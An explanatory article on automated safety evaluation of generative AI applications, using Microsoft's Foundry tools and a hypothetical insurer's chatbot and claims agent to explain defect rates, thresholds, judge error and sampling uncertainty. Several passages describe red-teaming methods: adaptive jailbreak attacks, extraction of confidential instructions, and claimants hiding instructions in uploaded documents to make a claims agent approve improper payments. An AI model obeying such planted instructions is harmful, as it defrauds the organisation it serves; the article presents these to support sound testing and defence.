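# Automated safety evaluation as part of AI risk management

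## Applications, risks and controls

Generative AI models learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce new text, images or audio. Organisations usually build products around these models, such as customer service chatbots or tools that summarise documents, and those products sometimes give false, offensive or dangerous answers. Automated safety evaluation is one way to measure how often this happens. Software supplies the test prompts, grades the answers, or does both, and reports the share of answers that are unsafe.

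Automated safety evaluation is one part of risk management, in which an organisation identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept and acts on the rest. The value of a good test result depends on the other parts of that process and on where the organisation uses the product.

### Models, applications and deployments

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the usual definitions ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A generative AI application is a system that combines a generative model with instructions, data sources, filters, tools and a user interface. In the *International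 AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Often one company develops the model and another uses it to build an application, such as a customer service chatbot.

A deployment is an application used in a particular setting. This setting, called the deployment environment, includes who uses the application, for what purpose, with which permissions and under whose supervision. Many applications can use the same model, and each application can have several deployments.

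A fault in an AI system can lie in the underlying model or in the application built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court attributed the fault to the application's developer rather than the underlying model, because components outside the model had drawn out the behaviour. An organisation that writes its own instructions for a bought-in model can therefore create a problem that the original model did not have. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where changes to the surrounding product could not remove it.

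The same model and software can cause very different harm in different settings, even if the error rate is the same. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* gives the example of an application that summarises text. An inaccurate summary of online articles leaves a reader slightly misinformed, but a similar error in a summary of doctors' notes can omit an allergy or misstate a dose for the next clinician. Microsoft therefore tells customers to list the possible harms for their own combination of model, application and deployment scenario.

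The model's developer cannot draw up that list for them. *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that developers often have no information about how a customer will use a system, and that deployers may not notice when their particular use carries risks the developer never saw. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and is now revising.

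Records of actual incidents suggest the same. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by what had gone wrong. It counted 301 failures in how people used the technology and 118 in its development and evaluation. For an ordinary business, these counts probably understate the share of failures that come from the software itself. Malicious use accounts for 198 of the failures, much of it deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and the press is more likely to report deepfakes than a safety feature that failed during testing.

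In the court cases in the same data, which are more informative for a deployer, people presented a court with false information that an AI system had generated. Li and colleagues judged that the harm required both the system to produce the falsehood and a person to pass it on unchecked. They also found that most reported incidents harmed people who had not used the system, so a deployer has to consider non-users too.

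### Risk, controls and what remains

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. NIST uses this definition, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows a nearly identical one in the EU AI Act. Suppose one chatbot is often curt with customers, and another very rarely tells someone to ignore a smell of gas. An organisation that looked only at frequency would fix the curt chatbot first, even though the other could cause far more serious harm.

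A test's failure rate estimates how often the application gives a bad answer to the test prompts, which is only part of the likelihood of harm. Whether anybody acts on such an answer, and how much harm it does them, depends on the deployment. NIST warns that measurements from a controlled environment may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. It adds that an organisation's inability to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is high or low.

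Organisations lower risk with controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. VMIA, the government insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, illustrates them in *Design, implement and evaluate your controls* with a fictional rural hospital whose risks include fire. Fire safety training for staff is a preventive control because it makes a fire less likely. Smoke alarms are a detective control because they alert people to a fire in time to respond. Property insurance is a corrective control because it pays for repairs, which reduces the hospital's final cost from the fire.

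Even with controls in place, a building can still burn and a patient can still suffer harm that no payout repairs. The risk that remains is called residual risk. NIST considers that trying to eliminate it entirely can be counterproductive, since some failures will happen whatever an organisation does, and an organisation that expects otherwise may waste scarce resources. Documenting the residual risk is still useful because it requires the provider to think the risk through and informs the users who are exposed to it.

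AI applications have the same types of controls. A limit on what an application may do is preventive, a log that flags unusual activity is detective, and a plan for rolling back to an earlier version is corrective. Some measures belong to more than one type, such as a filter that detects unsafe answers and blocks them.

Automated safety evaluation is useful because it can detect potential harms before an application is released, but it does not reduce risk unless the team acts on the results. Microsoft recommends that customers treat measurement as a separate stage: they first identify potential harms, then measure them, mitigate them, and measure again to check whether the mitigation worked.

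The evaluation itself may also be a poor control. VMIA judges a control by whether it addresses the intended risk, covers most or all of it, operates as expected and reacts in time. An evaluation before release does well on timing, but how well it meets the other criteria depends on the prompts and the grading, and a deployer cannot assume that either is good.

### Microsoft's advice to users of its evaluation tool

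Microsoft offers an automated safety evaluation tool in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. One language model sends hostile prompts to the customer's application and another grades its answers. Microsoft also publishes a transparency note that explains what the technology can do, where it falls short and what choices its users face.

The note closes by advising customers to use the evaluations alongside other AI risk management practices rather than rely on the outputs alone. They should also check the results as closely as the risk of the application's operating environment warrants.

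Microsoft says the tool can rate content as too severe or not severe enough, and may label severely violent content "very low" or "low". Even when a label is applied as intended, it can mislead a human reviewer who has a different idea of what counts as low severity. Microsoft did not design the tool to replace people who attack an application by hand with its particular field, uses and users in mind. It wants human reviewers, such as domain experts, to assess before release whether the testing was thorough enough. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations, even on models that Microsoft has already evaluated.

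Microsoft's advice is sound, because a severity grade doesn't show who will read an answer or what they can do with it, so someone has to supply that knowledge. It also leaves the decision and much of the blame with the customer, and a cynic could read it as a disclaimer. Its main weakness is that Microsoft does not specify how much scrutiny different deployments need. "Appropriate" scrutiny could mean ten minutes with a spreadsheet or a month of expert review.

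An organisation that uses automated safety evaluation alongside other controls needs to work out what the evaluation adds. A filter, a human reviewer and a test before release may all catch the same bad answer, in which case one of them adds little, or each may catch what the others miss. An evaluation tool also supplies only a small part of a risk management programme, which covers the roles, rules, assessments, controls and records an organisation uses to manage the risks of its AI applications.

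How much scrutiny is enough depends partly on money. VMIA asks whether it is worthwhile to spend 500,000 dollars upgrading a building that an organisation will leave within twelve months, and notes that money spent on one control cannot be spent on other work. Weeks of expert testing raise the same problem. One way to handle it is to sort deployments into risk tiers, each with a minimum level of scrutiny.

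### An insurer with three deployments

A hypothetical insurer that sells home and travel policies buys access to one generative model from an outside developer and uses it in three deployments.

Deployment A helps claims employees draft letters to customers. It has access to the claim file but cannot send anything; an employee reads, corrects and sends every draft. A draft that cites an exclusion the policy does not contain harms the customer only if the employee misses the error. Employees do miss errors, especially in text that is usually right. Bengio and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely on automated systems without scrutinizing their output enough.

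Deployment B is a chatbot on the insurer's public website that answers questions about policies. Anyone can use it, including people without a policy and people trying to get an embarrassing answer they can share. It draws on the policy documents and cannot change a policy or pay a claim, but no employee sees its answers before customers do. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that their policy covers flood damage, they may turn down other cover and discover the error only after a flood.

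Deployment C is an agent, which here means an application that can take actions as well as produce text. The term has no legal definition in the EU, but the European Commission expects agents typically to contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems under the AI Act. The insurer's agent receives a claim form with photographs and receipts and compares them with the policy. It automatically approves claims below a fixed amount and sends all others to an employee. Each wrongly approved payment is small, but the same error can recur across many claims before anyone checks, and some claimants have a motive to cause it. They could hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded document, which Microsoft calls an indirect prompt attack.

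All three deployments use the same model, so whatever its developer reports about its safety is the same for each. A false statement about flood cover would reach an employee in A and a customer in B, and in C it could lead directly to a payment.

Real insurers already work in ways close to C. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. The software extracts details from invoices, compares them with policy data, and sends the case to a human expert when it is uncertain. This may be nearer to conventional automation than to a generative agent, but simple claims go through without an employee's approval. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a different arrangement for food that spoils in Australian households after a storm, in which AI agents process claims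 under 500 Australian dollars and a person carries out a final review. The invented insurer's agent has no such review below its limit.

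## How an automated safety evaluation works

Before the insurer opens its website chatbot to the public, it wants to know how often a hostile user could get the chatbot to give a hateful answer. Employees could type in several hundred provocations and read the replies, but they would have to repeat this after every change to the chatbot. An automated safety evaluation uses language models to do most of this work, although people still have to decide what to look for.

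*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) described an automated safety evaluation system at Microsoft. One language model played the user, the model under test replied, and GPT-4 graded the replies. *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* (Minsoo, 2024) announced a public preview for customers, and *Generally Available* (skohlmeier, 2026) announced the full release of Foundry's evaluations. The product now covers more risks than it did in 2024, but the steps are much the same.

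### Defining the harm

An evaluation starts with a written definition of one harm and, usually, a scale for its severity. Microsoft defines hateful and unfair content as language that expresses hate toward people or social groups, or represents them unfairly, and grades it from 0 to 7. Scores of 0 and 1 ("very low") are for neutral, informative uses of related terms. Scores of 2 and 3 ("low") cover content that includes factual accounts of a group's experiences and negative remarks about an individual that are unrelated to a group. Slurs and direct insults against groups start at 4, and scores of 6 and 7 are for content with hostile, violent or criminal intent, such as encouragement of hate crimes.

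The names of these bands are a little misleading, because "low" includes acceptable answers, such as those that defend a social group.

Microsoft has similar scales for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its other safety evaluators only report whether they detected copyrighted text, insecure code, unfounded claims about someone's emotional state or social group, or signs that the application obeyed instructions hidden in a document.

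None of these would detect the insurer's flood error, because a polite, false statement that a policy covers flood damage contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm and would score 0 on all four scales. The insurer needs a separate test, and the nearest standard one is groundedness, which measures whether the source documents support an answer. Magooda and colleagues measured groundedness by giving a model documents and a question, with instructions to answer only from the documents. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 (the documents contradict it) to 5 (it follows from them), so a low score is worse, unlike on the other four scales.

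Magooda and colleagues leave the definitions, examples and grading instructions to experts in each harm, and think writing them is probably the hardest part of the method. If a definition is badly written, the software still produces a percentage, with no warning that it is meaningless.

### Writing the prompts and collecting answers

Few organisations already have a thousand hostile questions, so the software generates them from templates. A template in Magooda and colleagues' system describes a simulated user and what that user wants, with gaps for details such as a name or topic. The insurer might write one about a traveller who complains about fellow passengers and tries to get the chatbot to agree with an insult about their nationality. Filling 20 templates with 50 sets of details each produces 1,000 test cases.

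A language model then plays each user and can go beyond the templates, which makes the test more varied. But the simulated users may not behave like real ones. Magooda and colleagues warn that the model may also fail to reproduce how some demographic groups write, in which case the test would underestimate harm to those groups.

In Foundry, Microsoft generates the attacks with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that has had extra training. Customers can also supply their own prompts, such as those their staff wrote while trying to break the application. Minsoo explains that a developer connects the simulator to the application with a short piece of code, then chooses how many conversations to run and how long each may last.

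The simulator only sends inputs and records outputs, so it needs no access to the inside of the application. The same prompts can go to the bare model, to the application without its filters, or to the finished product. Results can differ greatly between these configurations, so a report that omits the one tested is hard to use.

The insurer sends its 1,000 prompts to Deployment B, the website chatbot. The chatbot has its normal instructions and policy documents, but the insurer has switched off the output filter to find out how much the filter will have to catch.

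### From grades to a defect rate

An LLM judge now grades the 1,000 answers. The judge is a language model that receives the prompt, the answer, the definition, the scale and usually some graded examples. It returns a score and a short reason for it. Magooda and colleagues found that the same answer sometimes got different scores on different runs, so they had the judge grade each answer several times, for instance five or seven, and used the most common score. This made the scores more stable but required more computing. Judges make other mistakes too, but the calculations below treat their scores as correct.

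Microsoft's transparency note and an older version, *Transparency Note for Azure AI Studio safety evaluations*, which predates the product's current name, both name a second GPT-4o model as the judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Microsoft's guide to the individual evaluators mentions only "hosted evaluation language models". A new judge could change the score of an unchanged application, so a customer who compares results over a long period should ask whether the judge has changed.

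The next step turns each score into a pass or a fail. Foundry's default threshold on the 0–7 scales is 3: an answer that scores 3 or less passes, and a higher score fails. The defect rate is then the share of answers that fail:

**defect rate = answers graded above the threshold ÷ all answers graded**

Suppose that 40 of the insurer's 1,000 answers score above 3. The defect rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%.

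Much depends on the threshold. Say the judge gave 880 answers a score of 0 or 1, 50 answers a 2, 30 answers a 3, 32 answers a 4 or 5, and 8 answers a 6 or 7. The insurer could report any of these figures:

| Highest score that passes | Answers that fail | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 12% |
| 2 | 70 | 7% |
| 3 (Foundry's default) | 40 | 4% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.8% |

The chatbot gave the same 1,000 answers in every row. Two suppliers who advertise failure rates of 12% and 0.8% could therefore be selling the same product, so a buyer should ask for the threshold and preferably the whole distribution of scores. The wording of the rule can also matter. If the insurer counted scores of "3 or above" as failures, rather than scores "above 3", its failure rate would rise from 4% to 7%.

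Microsoft suggests that customers consider adjusting the threshold if their field is more sensitive than others to some content. But a stricter threshold isn't always more useful. If the insurer let only scores of 0 and 1 pass, some of its 120 "failures" could be answers in which the chatbot defended the group that the user was insulting. The severity threshold only determines whether one answer counts as a failure, so the insurer has to decide separately how many failures it will accept before release.

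All 1,000 prompts were attempts to provoke a hateful answer, but most real customers will ask about things like lost luggage. The share of customers who receive a hateful answer could therefore be far lower than 4%. It could also be higher if the public finds an attack that the templates missed.

Magooda and colleagues treat defect rates as relative measurements. They take a rate of 0% to mean only that the system did not appear to fail any test in that set. They recommend using the rates to compare systems on identical tests and to check whether a fix has worked.

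Magooda and colleagues' comparison of three unnamed models shows how automated evaluation can help a buyer. One model reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of tests, against 17.9% for each of the others. It also revealed its confidential instructions in 79.4% of attempts, against 51.5% and 53%. A company worried about copyright or secrecy would have good reason to avoid that model. The three scored between 17.1% and 17.7% on violent content, too close to favor any of them. Two of the models had identical rates for songs, books and news, and the researchers suspected that their tests might be too limited to distinguish the two.

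### Fixed benchmarks and simulated attacks

The insurer could also have used a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of grading the answers. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares a benchmark to a school exam, with the prompts as the question paper, the metric as the marking scale and the evaluator as the teacher.

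An evaluator can be a language model or a set of simple rules. IMDA recommends rules for objective checks, such as whether a number matches, because they are cheap and always give the same result. Rules miss paraphrases and implied insults, which LLM judges handle better. A judge trained for one harm can be more consistent than a general model, but it takes data and money to build and may work badly on anything else.

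IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. Sets of that size can reveal common failures but are nearly useless for finding rare ones. If each answer has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA puts the number at roughly 10,000 for each type of risk, which is much too low because that many prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing a failure.

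Benchmarks are best at finding problems that somebody has already thought of. They work less well for long conversations, because their questions are fixed in advance and don't change with the application's replies.

In an adaptive simulated attack, an attacking model sends a prompt, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the result to write its next prompt. IMDA calls this automated red teaming and describes a test of AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. The testing company Prism Eval and the airport chose six priority areas, including misinformation, hate and physical violence. Prism Eval's software then kept revising its prompts based on how misleading or unsafe the chatbot's replies were.

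An adaptive attack may find weaknesses that nobody would have thought to test for in a benchmark. But the next version of the application will face different prompts, so a change in the score may come from the attacker rather than the application. A sensible compromise is to save the successful attacks and add them to a fixed set of prompts for testing later versions.

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, part of Foundry, runs simulated attacks and reports an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Minsoo describes another measure, the "jailbreak defect rate". A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. The software runs a set of hostile prompts twice, with and without known jailbreaks added, and counts how often the jailbreak made the answer more severe. An increase in severity from 0 to 1 therefore counts, although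 both scores pass at the default threshold. The insurer could not meaningfully compare the jailbreak defect rate with its 4%.

### Tests for agents

Deployment C, the insurer's claims agent, could do harm without writing anything offensive. For example, it could pay a fraudulent claim or show one customer's medical receipts to another. A test that grades only the agent's text would miss the fraudulent payment.

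Microsoft (2025) extended its simulated attacks to agents, testing whether an agent leaks sensitive data, takes prohibited actions or strays from its task. The tests also examine the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to other software, such as the payment system. To test for prohibited actions, the customer supplies a policy and descriptions of the agent's tools, and the software writes attacks based on them.

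Microsoft's example policy requires a person to confirm financial transactions. The insurer's agent approves small claims without that confirmation, so it could fail the test whenever it worked as designed. The insurer would have to write a rule about its own payment limit instead, or it could treat the failures as a reason to reconsider whether those payments should be automatic.

Foundry can also test for hidden instructions that a dishonest claimant might put in an uploaded document. The software places an attack in the data that a simulated tool returns, then checks whether the agent does something unsafe. Microsoft cautions that this synthetic data does not represent real data and that the test can produce false positives.

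Whether the insurer can use these tests depends on how it built the agent. Microsoft lists support for several types of agent that run on Foundry, but not for agents hosted elsewhere or for several common kinds of tool call. Microsoft (2026) previewed other evaluations for agents built with any software framework.

The same announcement introduced ASSERT, a free, open-source tool that turns written policies into tests. The insurer could give ASSERT the rule "never approve a claim above the limit" and have it generate situations designed to get the agent to break that rule. A related Foundry feature, Rubric, writes the grading criteria from a description of the agent and its use. This saves a lot of work, but if the description leaves out a risk, the criteria may well leave it out too. Microsoft keeps policy and subject experts involved in its internal version of this process, according to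 its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

### Testing the whole application and its parts

IMDA uses the term "output testing" for a test that runs the whole application, with all its safeguards in place, and checks only its outputs. This comes closest to what a customer will experience. Component testing examines the parts: the model, its instructions, the filters, or the search system that finds relevant documents.

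Suppose an output test shows the insurer's chatbot giving wrong answers about floods. The search system may have fetched the travel policy instead of the home policy, or it may have fetched the right policy and the model may not have used it. For this reason, skohlmeier recommends measuring the two steps separately, and Microsoft's *Built-in evaluators* lists separate evaluators for retrieval and groundedness. The insurer would need both, because an answer that accurately summarises the wrong policy can get a perfect groundedness score and still mislead the customer.

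For agents, the same list includes checks on whether the agent chose the right tool, gave it correct inputs and used the result properly. If Deployment C pays the wrong amount, these checks can help the insurer find out whether the agent misread the receipt or entered the figure incorrectly.

Component tests are worth running even when the final answers look correct, because they can find faults that output tests miss. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly although its search system has retrieved irrelevant documents. The model may have relied on its training or guessed, and it may get the next question wrong.

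A team can test a component on its own, for instance by feeding a filter safe and unsafe texts and counting its mistakes. It can also run the whole application with and without the component and compare the results. Microsoft took the second approach with MAI-Image-1, an image-generation model. Its testers began with no external safeguards and found that hostile prompts could produce a limited number of harmful images. They then switched on filters for prompts and images, looked at what still got through, and added detectors for those cases.

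The insurer got its 4% result by testing the chatbot without its output filter, but customers will only use the chatbot with the filter on. To learn what customers would see, the insurer has to run the same prompts again with the filter on. Comparing the two results would show how much the filter helps against these particular attacks.

### Evaluation and runtime filters

A runtime filter can closely resemble an evaluation, because both examine text and judge whether it is unsafe. Sometimes they share a classifier, the software that makes this judgment. Microsoft's evaluator for copyrighted text sends answers to a service in Azure AI Content Safety, the product line that also supplies Microsoft's runtime filters.

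A content filter acts while somebody is using the application, whereas an evaluation produces a report. Microsoft describes filters with four levels, from safe to high severity. They leave safe content alone, often block medium-severity content and automatically block the most severe. The insurer's judge flagged 40 answers in its evaluation, but if the insurer does nothing, the chatbot can give similar answers to customers the next day.

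Microsoft's Task Adherence is a runtime control that checks an agent's proposed tool call before the agent carries it out. Microsoft built it on the same framework as its agent evaluators. In Deployment C, a control of this kind could stop an improper payment before the money left the insurer's account. An evaluation could use similar criteria to count how often the agent proposes improper payments in tests, but it could not stop one in a live claim.

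An evaluation can also be more thorough than a filter, which has to produce a result while the customer waits. For example, an evaluation can grade the same answer seven times overnight.

If the insurer filters and grades its chatbot's answers with the same classifier and threshold, the grader will tend to pass everything the filter lets through. The defect rate could then fall close to zero even if customers were still receiving hateful answers that the classifier fails to recognise. The insurer would be more likely to notice these answers if it used a different judge or had people grade a sample.

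skohlmeier describes using the same Foundry evaluators during development, after each change to the software, and on a sample of real traffic. On real traffic, the evaluators score answers that customers have already read, so they can alert staff to a rising number of unsafe answers but can't filter them out.

### What Microsoft's tool covers

Microsoft says its safety evaluations currently work best on English text. If the insurer's chatbot also answers in Spanish or Polish, a good score on its English answers is only weak evidence that those answers are safe.

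There are gaps in English too. Microsoft's definition of hateful and unfair content mentions disability, sexual orientation and religion, among other characteristics, but its transparency note says that the tests don't cover disability, sexuality or religion. They cover some groups defined by gender, race, ancestry, ethnicity and nationality. A travel insurer gets many questions from disabled customers about medical equipment and existing conditions, yet its chatbot could score well for "hate and unfairness" without being tested on whether it can be made to demean a disabled person.

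Microsoft considers its measures of sexual, violent and self-harm content less developed than its measure of hate. It describes their definitions as preliminary and makes weaker claims about how well the tests represent how those harms occur. The topics are also limited. For self-harm, Microsoft's examples are intentional death, intentional injury and eating disorders.

How much the software can automate also depends on the task. According to Microsoft, it can simulate hostile users for six tasks, including summarising documents and rewriting text, but it supports automatic grading for only two, question answering and conversation. Those two suit the website chatbot. For Deployment A, which drafts letters to customers, the insurer might be able to generate the prompts but then need another way to grade the drafts.

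Some of these limits may be out of date. The transparency note still says that customers cannot extend the evaluations, but skohlmeier announced a preview of custom evaluators in March 2026. With those, the insurer can write its own instructions for a judge, or a short program that checks answers against its business rules. The limits on demographic groups and topics are the same in the older version of the note, so a customer should not assume that Microsoft has fixed them.

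A custom evaluator only helps with grading. To find out how the chatbot treats disabled travellers, the insurer also needs prompts about them, which somebody has to think of. This is one reason the tool does not replace human red teaming, in which people attack the chatbot by hand.

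## How far an evaluation result can be trusted

The insurer's test of its website chatbot gave a defect rate of 4%, or 40 failures in 1,000 answers. That figure could mislead the insurer for four reasons. The judge may have graded some answers wrongly. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind might have produced more or fewer failures. The prompts may have little in common with what customers type. And the chatbot may behave differently in a test than with the public.

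These errors need different remedies. A test with 10,000 new prompts would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for a biased judge or unrealistic prompts, so the insurer could end up with a precise but inaccurate estimate.

### Mistakes by the judge

For each type of harm, Microsoft compared its judge's scores with people's scores on 500 English texts, 250 images that a model had generated from text, and 250 outputs from prompts that combined text and images. It counted how often the two scores, on a 0–7 scale, matched exactly, to within one level, and to within two. Agreement was high for self-harm and sexual content and lower for violence and hate.

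This is only weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Microsoft does not give the match rates, so a customer can't tell whether "high" means 80% or 98%. The people and the judge also worked from different guidelines, which had diverged most for hate, so some of the disagreement may come from the guidelines rather than from the judge's errors. All the samples were single exchanges, and Microsoft warns that the results may not hold for longer conversations.

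The tolerance also hides errors that matter. If a person scores an answer 5 and the judge scores it 3, the scores match to within two levels. But at Foundry's default threshold the answer fails on the person's score and passes on the judge's. A customer who wants to know whether to believe a defect rate needs two other figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags.
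- **Specificity** is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes.

With these, the insurer can correct its result. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The judge flags some answers correctly, which make up *p* × sensitivity of the total, and flags others by mistake, which make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate is the sum of the two:

**observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)**

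Solving for *p* gives:

***p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Suppose the insurer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate is then (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 2.6%, which means about 26 of the 1,000 answers were hateful. The judge caught 21 of them, missed 5, and flagged 19 harmless answers. Nearly half of the 40 flags were false, even though the judge wrongly flags only 2% of harmless answers, because far more answers were harmless than hateful.

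For the same reason, a small change in specificity makes a large difference. The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.80 and the observed rate at 4%.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | False flags among the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 3.8% | 10 |
| 0.98 | 2.6% | 19 |
| 0.97 | 1.3% | 30 |
| 0.96 | 0% | 40 |

At a specificity of 0.95, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The insurer would have to conclude that its specificity estimate was wrong for these answers or that chance had distorted the result. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity back at 0.98, the formula gives a true rate of 3.4% at a sensitivity of 0.60 and 2.2% at a sensitivity of 0.95.

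A supplier may instead advertise the share of answers that its judge grades correctly. This figure is nearly useless when failures are rare. The judge in the example is right about 97.5% of the time, but a judge that passed every answer without reading it would be right 97.4% of the time.

People have to grade some of the answers to find the sensitivity and specificity. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Singapore and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The insurer could have staff read all 40 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 960 that passed. Suppose they agree with 21 of the flags and find one hateful answer among the 200. One in 200 scales up to about 5 in 960, which again gives a total of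 26 hateful answers.

This estimate is uncertain mainly because it relies on a single missed answer. Finding one in 200 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 26 missed answers among the 960, so the true total could be as high as 47. If staff checked only the flags, which are few and more interesting to read, the insurer would have no idea what the judge misses.

These figures also apply only to material similar to that used to measure them. A judge that detects crude insults may do much worse on insinuation, and its sensitivity would fall if the next version of the chatbot produced subtler insults.

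A second judge costs less than a team of readers, but agreement between two judges does not prove that either is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. It used one language model to sort the wrong answers by cause and another to repeat the work. The two chose the same cause in 84% of 1,492 cases, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. Yet one judge labelled 40% of the cases near misses and the other only 32%. Sorting wrong answers to puzzles is a different job from grading hate, so the 84% does not apply to the insurer's judge. A defect rate could still vary between judges in the same way, because it too measures how often a judge applied one label.

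Human checks can find faults unrelated to severity. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested several language models that recommended homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says staff who read the raw data found invented facts and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. A broken template is a particularly serious fault in a safety test. If the traveller's complaint never reaches the chatbot, the chatbot will probably give a polite and harmless answer, and the judge will correctly pass it, even though the test hasn't shown how the chatbot responds to the complaint.

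### The size of the sample

Even with a perfect judge, the insurer might have got 33 failures or 48 from another set of 1,000 prompts. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For 40 failures in 1,000 independent trials, the interval runs from about 3% to 5.4%. For 4 failures in 100, also a 4% rate, it runs from about 1.6% to almost 10%.

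A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper limit after a perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit after 300 trials rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

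All of this assumes that the trials are independent, but the insurer's are not. The insurer made its 1,000 prompts by filling each of 20 templates 50 times. The chatbot may fail many of the 50 prompts from one template and none from another. In that case, the test provides much less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts would.

Kelly and colleagues' questions came in families of four closely related versions, and for the 12 best models the correlation between results in the same family was 0.09 to 0.20. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent prompts divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *r* is the correlation. With 50 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, near the low end of Kelly and colleagues' range, the insurer's 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval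 widens to roughly 2% to 8%. The insurer's own correlation, which it can estimate from its results, could be higher or lower. The insurer would learn more from 200 templates filled five times each than from 20 templates filled 50 times.

How wide the interval should be also depends on what the insurer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the questions that might have been in it. In its analysis of 22 language models on three well-known benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for chance in which questions ended up in the test. According to *New Report*, NIST's overview of the work, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark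 without differing significantly on the wider set of questions.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when the insurer reruns the same 1,000 prompts to check a fix. If it wants to tell its board that the chatbot resists hateful provocation in general, it needs generalized accuracy and has to report the wider interval.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical technique, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It often gives narrower intervals than simpler methods but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on both a set of logic tasks and a set of table-reading tasks, but the averages hid a difference in how the results varied. The models answered each table-reading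 question fairly consistently but found some questions much harder than others. The logic questions differed less from one another, and the models answered each one less consistently.

An ordinary business probably doesn't need the mixed model. Kelly and colleagues used a simpler method. They recalculated their results many times from random selections of whole families and took the interval from the spread of those results. The insurer could do the same with whole templates.

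### Prompts that differ from real use

NIST's generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. For the insurer, these are other hostile prompts that its templates might have produced, not ordinary customers' questions. Zero failures in 300 trials sets an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for the public's questions only if the 300 prompts were a random sample of those questions. If staff wrote the prompts, the limit applies to the kind of prompts staff write.

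The insurer can partly correct for this if it knows what people ask. Suppose records from its staffed chat service show that 1 message in 200 is hostile. Suppose the chatbot gives a hateful answer to 2.6% of hostile messages and to 1 in 100,000 of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, 500 would be hostile and produce 13 hateful answers, and the rest would produce about one. If somebody posted an attack online that worked half the time, and every hostile user copied it, the same 500 messages would produce 250 hateful answers. The share of hostile messages and the attacks people choose affect the total as much as the chatbot does, and an evaluation tool cannot supply either.

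Invented prompts can also be too easy. An employee testing the chatbot on flood cover might ask, "Does my policy cover damage caused by surface water?" A customer is more likely to write that the basement is wet and ask who pays. The chatbot could answer all the employee's questions correctly and still confuse the customer, so questions from real emails and calls make a better test.

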